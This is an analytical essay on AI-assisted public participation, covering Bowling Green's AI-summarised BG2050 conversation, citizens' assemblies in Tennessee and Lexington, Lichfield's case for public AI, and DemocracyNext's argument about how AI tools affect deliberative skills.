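Jigsaw, the company that made the tool, surveyed local leaders afterwards. It reports that 90% of them understood better what the community wanted, and that they estimated the report had saved them an average of 28 days of sifting through comments. These figures measure whether leaders found the report useful, but an inaccurate summary could also leave readers feeling well informed. Jigsaw's list of the subjects its survey covered includes satisfaction, feeling heard and social norms, but not accuracy.

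A proper test would check whether statements from the public support each claim in a summary, and whether ideas from smaller groups appear in proportion to their share of the input. In Bowling Green, one person could read all 3,940 ideas in about 11 hours, at ten seconds each, and compare them with the report. Nobody could do that with 22 million comments, so an agency would have to check random samples, which can easily miss an objection that only 50 people raised.

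Lukensmeyer offers an example in the tool's favor. It found that residents wanted Bowling Green to build its own identity and not try to be Nashville, a theme she thinks a generic tool would have missed. This is a clear advance on the bland statements from the 2023 experiment with Claude, a much older model. Still, this is one good example that she selected, and it concerns a popular theme, the kind a summary is least likely to leave out.

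Minority views are more at risk from the 80% threshold. If a group makes up a tenth of the people voting on an idea and all of them oppose it, the idea can still reach 90% support. The county's planning initiative, BG 2050 (2026), dealt with this in a second analysis of the same data, using a "Consensus Index" that measures how evenly support or opposition is spread across groups of respondents. The index sorts ideas into broad support, shared opposition and polarization, so it serves much the same purpose as Polis's group-informed consensus.

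The second analysis found strong agreement on sidewalks, protecting farmland and building sewers and drains before new housing. Opinion was mixed on rent regulation, fluoride and nuclear energy. Residents disliked the idea of more billboards along the interstate and tended to dislike branding the town as an "AI capital". Officials would have learned little about these disputes from a list of the most popular ideas. But the index depends on votes, so it doesn't help with ordinary public comments.

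### What the county did with the results

Eight volunteer groups, covering subjects such as housing, tourism and "storytelling", had started meeting before the public conversation. They reviewed the public's ideas together with their own and wrote recommendations, which a local consulting firm, InnoEngine, combined into the *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026). The plan went to the county's governing body on 30 April with nine priority initiatives.

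The first three initiatives are promoting a consistent story about the area, attracting new kinds of talent and supporting start-ups. Residents had backed help for entrepreneurs, but regional branding looks more like the volunteers' idea than the public's. The fifth initiative, planning that combines infrastructure, housing, historic areas and farmland, is closer to what people voted for. The initiatives are so broad that almost any popular idea would fit under one of them, so it is hard to tell how much difference a million votes made.

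Land-use policy will be a firmer test because it must set what people may build and where. County planning staff are using the second analysis to draft goals for a new comprehensive plan, and they scheduled more meetings and surveys from August 2026 to the end of the year. The Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026) lists the plan's completion date as the end of 2027.

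## Political commitment and control of AI in government

Lichfield thinks participation usually fails at the point Warren County has now reached, when officials have to act on what they heard. In the 2025 interview with Lux Capital, he said "the processes themselves are worked out" and that the hard part is getting people to take them seriously. He blames organizers as well as politicians, because organizers often don't try to win officials over.

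### Conditions for success

In 2026, Lichfield told That Business of Meaning that an assembly can take hold only if several conditions are all met. There has to be a thorny problem that everybody agrees politicians are failing to solve. The politicians have to agree to take notice of the process, and the public has to know about it and understand what makes it better than the alternatives. The participants then have to reach a consensus that the politicians adopt, which proves the concept.

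Lichfield's model is Ireland, which held citizens' assemblies on abortion and same-sex marriage after politicians had failed to settle either issue. Voters then approved changes on both in referendums. He describes the Irish assembly as "almost a branch of government" and thinks it helped that the public could follow how members with opposing views came to understand each other.

The last condition is partly circular, since the other three are supposed to bring about adoption. The list therefore explains how assemblies become a habit better than it predicts whether a government will listen to its first one. It also doesn't explain why politicians would commit themselves in advance. Lichfield guesses that it takes a crisis. The 2020 protests were the crisis behind Seattle's participatory budgeting, though he says feelings about the results were mixed.

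### Tennessee and Lexington

Lichfield cares most about whether officials make a commitment before the process begins, and he has written about two American cases that differ on this.

In August 2023, 11 Tennesseans spent three days in the town of Franklin discussing guns. They included a firearms instructor, a pastor, a therapist and a high school teacher who, Lichfield says, had seen several of her students shot dead. Starts With Us (2023), which organized the meeting to reduce political polarization, published the participants' eight proposals. Lichfield recalled that nobody on the pro-gun side was really willing to discuss gun control legislation, but one proposal would let courts temporarily take firearms from people at risk of committing violence. Another, supported by a majority of the group but not all of it, would require a permit to carry a loaded handgun in public. Others, such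 as training in responsible gun ownership, were closer to his description.

The organizers then put the proposals online for comment. About 30,000 people responded and five proposals won majority support, including the one on temporary removal, according to WPLN's *How the Tennessee 11 found common ground on gun safety proposals*. The respondents chose to take part, so the majorities are weak evidence of what Tennesseans in general think. But the mixed group had agreed on gun safety proposals, which state lawmakers had just failed to do in a special session.

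The group took its proposals to legislators only afterwards. In January 2024 it unveiled five at the State Capitol, invited all 132 legislators and asked for a bipartisan committee to consider the proposals, according to Starts With Us' *Jan. 9 Solutions Reveal Press Release* (2024). Lichfield says the organizers "didn't really lay any groundwork" with legislators, and he thinks one proposal was half adopted. The Convergence Center for Policy Resolution, which helped run the process, counts one legislative win across the three states where the program has operated.

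Lexington's politicians were involved from the start. Council members approached CivicLex in 2023 about how to revise the city charter, and the council promised to respond formally and publicly to whatever an assembly recommended, according to lexingtonky.news' *Inside Lexington's unusual experiment in citizen-led governance*. CivicLex surveyed more than 870 residents before the assembly's two questions were settled. The 36 members met seven times in March 2026, and a proposal needed 70% of their votes to pass, as lexingtonky.news' *Lexington's first Civic Assembly concludes. What did the group decide?* explains.

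Their three recommendations, on council pay, accountability and regular charter reviews, reached the council in June. Members voted unanimously to put the accountability and review measures on the November ballot, and 13–2 to add the pay rise (Snyder, 2026, *Lexington council members vote to put city charter amendments on November ballot*). Voters approved all three on 3 November (Snyder, 2026, *Lexington voters OK increased council pay, accountability measures, more*). On 5 December, James (2026) reported in *Lexington's charter changes to be implemented over the coming year* that city leaders had begun work on the changes and would put them into effect over the coming year.

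This went better than Richard Young of CivicLex had expected. In the spring he told Lichfield he wasn't sure the council would accept regular charter reviews, and he thought voters would balk at a pay rise for politicians.

Lexington's council had promised only to respond to the assembly's proposals, however, and could have rejected them. The pay proposal also suited its members, at least two of whom had cited low pay as a reason for not seeking re-election. The assembly proposed delaying the rise until 2031, so nobody was voting for an immediate raise, and the public would make the final decision. The other measures were more demanding of the council, since one makes members' attendance public and the other gives 36 residents chosen by lottery a regular role in reviewing the charter.

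Together, the cases support Lichfield's emphasis on early commitment but not his claim that every condition is necessary. Tennessee had an urgent problem that politicians had failed to solve, and a much larger public response than Lexington. Lexington still got all its recommendations adopted, even though its questions were obscure and Young admitted that many residents didn't know the assembly was happening.

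Two cases can't isolate the effect of a promise, though. Gun law divides American politicians far more than council pay does, and Young credits Lexington's nonpartisan government and accessible officials. Tennessee's legislature might have ignored the proposals even if the organizers had met with every legislator beforehand.

Neither Lichfield nor the organizers describe using AI in either process. Tennessee had an online feedback platform, and the Lexington members covered the walls with giant Post-its. The clearest success among Lichfield's American examples therefore came from a promise and a lottery, which fits his view that technology is secondary.

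### Two routes to a commitment

Lichfield hears two strategies from people who want more deliberation. Some say organizers must first persuade politicians that listening is in their interest. Others want to build a social movement around an assembly and use it to press politicians to take the results seriously. He thinks each strategy may suit different places. He compares them to the two main gay rights organizations in Britain when he was young, one of which lobbied inside institutions while the other demonstrated, and he thinks social movements need both approaches.

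Lexington took the first route, and Seattle's council acted under pressure from an existing movement. Starts With Us tried something like the second route, hoping citizens would use the Tennessee proposals to press politicians, but 30,000 online responses do not amount to a movement that can threaten a politician's seat.

Pressure can also weaken an assembly's authority, much of which comes from not belonging to one side. If campaigners convene an assembly to win a particular policy, opponents have a reason to distrust it. But politicians who volunteer to convene one will tend to choose questions that don't threaten them. Lichfield also sees a practical obstacle, since veteran campaigners and their funders care about who wins the next election, and a citizens' assembly doesn't help them with that.

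Assemblies are still rare in the United States. Lichfield counted one or perhaps two deliberative processes a year in American cities between 2019 and 2024, and "probably half a dozen" for 2026. His recent examples include one on housing in Akron, Ohio, and one on property taxes in Connecticut. The increase is encouraging, but it is small enough that a few funders could account for it.

Lichfield judges impact by whether citizens knew about the process, whether politicians adopted the results and whether there is a structure for repeating it. When he spoke, he said none of the American cities had answers to these questions yet. Lexington now has answers to two of them, because voters have written a recurring lottery into the charter. This also addresses his worry that a new mayor can drop a predecessor's experiment.

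### The case for public AI

Political commitment determines what officials do with the public's views, but someone also has to control the software that processes those views. In Bowling Green, for example, Google's Gemini produced the summaries. Lichfield worries that governments, businesses and civil society will all come to depend on infrastructure from a few AI companies, and that those companies would decide what gets built and what an AI system may say. He considers this a governance problem because citizens and governments would lose some control over their own fates.

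Lichfield advocates public AI, meaning AI models, data and computing run in the public interest and not owned by a for-profit company. Anyone could use it at around cost. The training data would be clean and free of copyrighted material, and scientists and small businesses could use public facilities to develop their own models. In *Policy 101*, a primer from the Harvard lab with which Lichfield is affiliated, Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir argue that a handful of companies control the leading models even though the models build on decades of publicly funded research.

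Lichfield explains public AI by comparing it to two British institutions. The National Health Service makes care affordable and available to everyone, and its size allows economies of scale. The BBC operates alongside private broadcasters with a mission to educate people and support healthy public debate, and it spreads British influence abroad. Public AI could offer affordable access, and developers could train it to bridge disagreements and avoid misinformation. Lichfield concedes that the health comparison is imperfect, because people expect public healthcare largely to replace private care, whereas public AI would exist alongside commercial products.

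Chatham House makes the BBC comparison in more detail. Radio was an immediate commercial success in the United States after the First World War, but the British saw it as a dangerous outgrowth of American capitalism. The BBC, founded in 1922, was meant to encourage people to adopt radio while protecting British values.

An extra listener costs a broadcaster almost nothing, but a public AI service would become more expensive as more people used it, because every answer uses computing power. The NHS has the same problem when more people need treatment. This makes funding harder, and Lichfield, who called the problem "tricky", doesn't claim to have solved it. He would like private investors to contribute, perhaps because smaller businesses want an alternative to the big AI companies. The BBC's early history gives this idea some support, since radio manufacturers owned the original company and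 wanted programs that would sell their sets. The BBC became a public corporation in 1927.

Laurence Pevsner doubted that Americans would accept the idea. People who like Claude or ChatGPT would ask why they should pay for a public version, and many on the left, who might otherwise support a public service, dislike AI. Lichfield agreed that it would be harder in the United States. He thought Europe or Britain might build public systems first and let Americans use them.

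Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing center released the language model Apertus in September 2025, along with its training data and methods. The board that governs the institutes is funding the wider research program from 2025 to 2028.

Apertus is also relevant to the main objection to public AI, which is that open models already suffice. Anyone can download and run these models, and some are small enough for a laptop or phone. Lichfield accepts that they will widen access to AI even without public AI. But he replies that users have no guarantee of what data went into them, that people still need computing power and a decent internet connection, and that a public model could "encode certain values".

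The point about data is sound for many open models, but a developer can meet it by publishing the data, as the Swiss did. A company or charity could do the same. The point about computing is stronger, because a free model is of little use to a town that can't afford to run it. But that is an argument for public data centers, which could run anybody's open model.

His point about values is his most distinctive and his riskiest. Lichfield distrusts politicians' incentives, so he ought to worry about a government choosing a public model's output on politics. The BBC comparison works only if the model is independent of ministers, and he did not explain in either interview who would choose its values.

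### Benefits and dangers inside government

Lichfield recommends *Rewiring Democracy*, a book by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, on the uses of AI within government. He says it lists the ways AI could help courts, bureaucracies, elections and political campaigns, and the ways it could "blow those things up". The benefits he has in mind are less bureaucracy and quicker responses, and the dangers are low-quality generated text and surveillance.

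Lichfield admires Estonia's automatic benefits, which spare citizens a form because the state already holds the information it needs. A less scrupulous government could use the same records to monitor people, so such a system depends on limiting who can see the data and what they can do with it.

Lichfield suggests that a government might show it is responsive by telling people how it is dealing with their complaints, rather than by advertising large programs. He mentions that people in the Biden administration complained that nobody knew about its investments. AI could make such individual replies practical. But it also lets people write complaints with very little effort, so an office that replied twice as fast could still fall behind, and automating both the complaints and the replies would help nobody.

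In the 2025 interview, Danny Crichton argued that people need a way to appeal against mistakes by both human officials and software. His reasons were that officials can be as much of a black box as software, and that governments have automated decisions for decades. Appeals would help someone whom an automated system wrongly refused a benefit, but they wouldn't stop surveillance, because people can't appeal against surveillance they don't know about.

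### Producing an output or helping people learn

Lichfield also separates uses of AI by their purpose, using two terms from education that he borrowed from an acquaintance. "Summative" use is meant to produce an output, such as a spreadsheet, an email or a business plan, while "formative" use is valued for the process, in which people learn something or build relationships. AI can help with both, he says, but few people get to think carefully about which they want, and employers often choose for them.

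A citizens' assembly produces recommendations and also teaches its members, so software can improve one result while damaging the other. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues develop this concern at length in *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (2026), a paper from DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies. Lichfield gave feedback on the paper but is not an author.

Chwalisz and colleagues argue that deliberation exercises seven abilities, which they compare to muscles: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. People lose these abilities if they don't practise them. They judge a tool by whether the ability remains when the tool is taken away, a test they borrow from the scientist David Krakauer. People who train with an abacus can still do arithmetic without one, so the abacus is "complementary". A tool is "competitive" if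 the ability declines once the tool is gone.

Lichfield's distinction depends on what somebody wants from AI, whereas this test depends on what happens to the person, so the two can lead to different conclusions. For example, an organizer may introduce a tool to help members learn and find that it does their thinking for them.

The paper sorts automation by its cost to participants:

- Transcription, translation and scheduling cost them almost nothing, because nobody becomes better at deliberating by typing up notes.
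- A first-draft summary or a filtered list of questions for experts does some of their work, but may be worth it if they can challenge and revise the result.
- Handing over facilitation, or the job of making sense of what people said, removes the activity that makes the exercise deliberation.

In some Japanese processes, members use an AI tool called Cartographer after hearing an expert. It prompts each person to work out what they think and what they don't yet understand, and the people at the table review the answers on a screen before discussion starts. This gives quieter members a better chance of being heard. Practitioners say that when organizers instead feed transcripts to a language model and present its summary to the group as "what you said", it puts a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own conclusions.

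The argument is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Chwalisz and colleagues say that few of these tools have gone through Krakauer's test, so they mostly reason about each tool's likely effect. They also acknowledge that a calculator may weaken mental arithmetic while making harder mathematics possible. Researchers could give some assemblies an AI summary, let others write their own, and compare how well members argue a few months later.

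Their warning applies mainly to assemblies. People who send comments to a government agency don't deliberate with each other anyway, so a model that summarizes their letters doesn't deprive them of practice in deliberating. Such a summary could do harm in a room of 36 people who came to work out a shared position.

What happened in Lexington suggests that this kind of participation is worth protecting. Young told The Renovator that he had watched people with strong positions hear new information and change their minds. One member said they had not left the house in years except for church, groceries and work. Young cared more about whether members felt heard and learned about local government than about how the city voted.

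But an assembly is an expensive way to build citizens' abilities. Young pointed out in Futurepolis that the $2 million some organizations raise for one assembly would permanently fund CivicLex's civics program, which teaches every student in the county's public schools how local government works.
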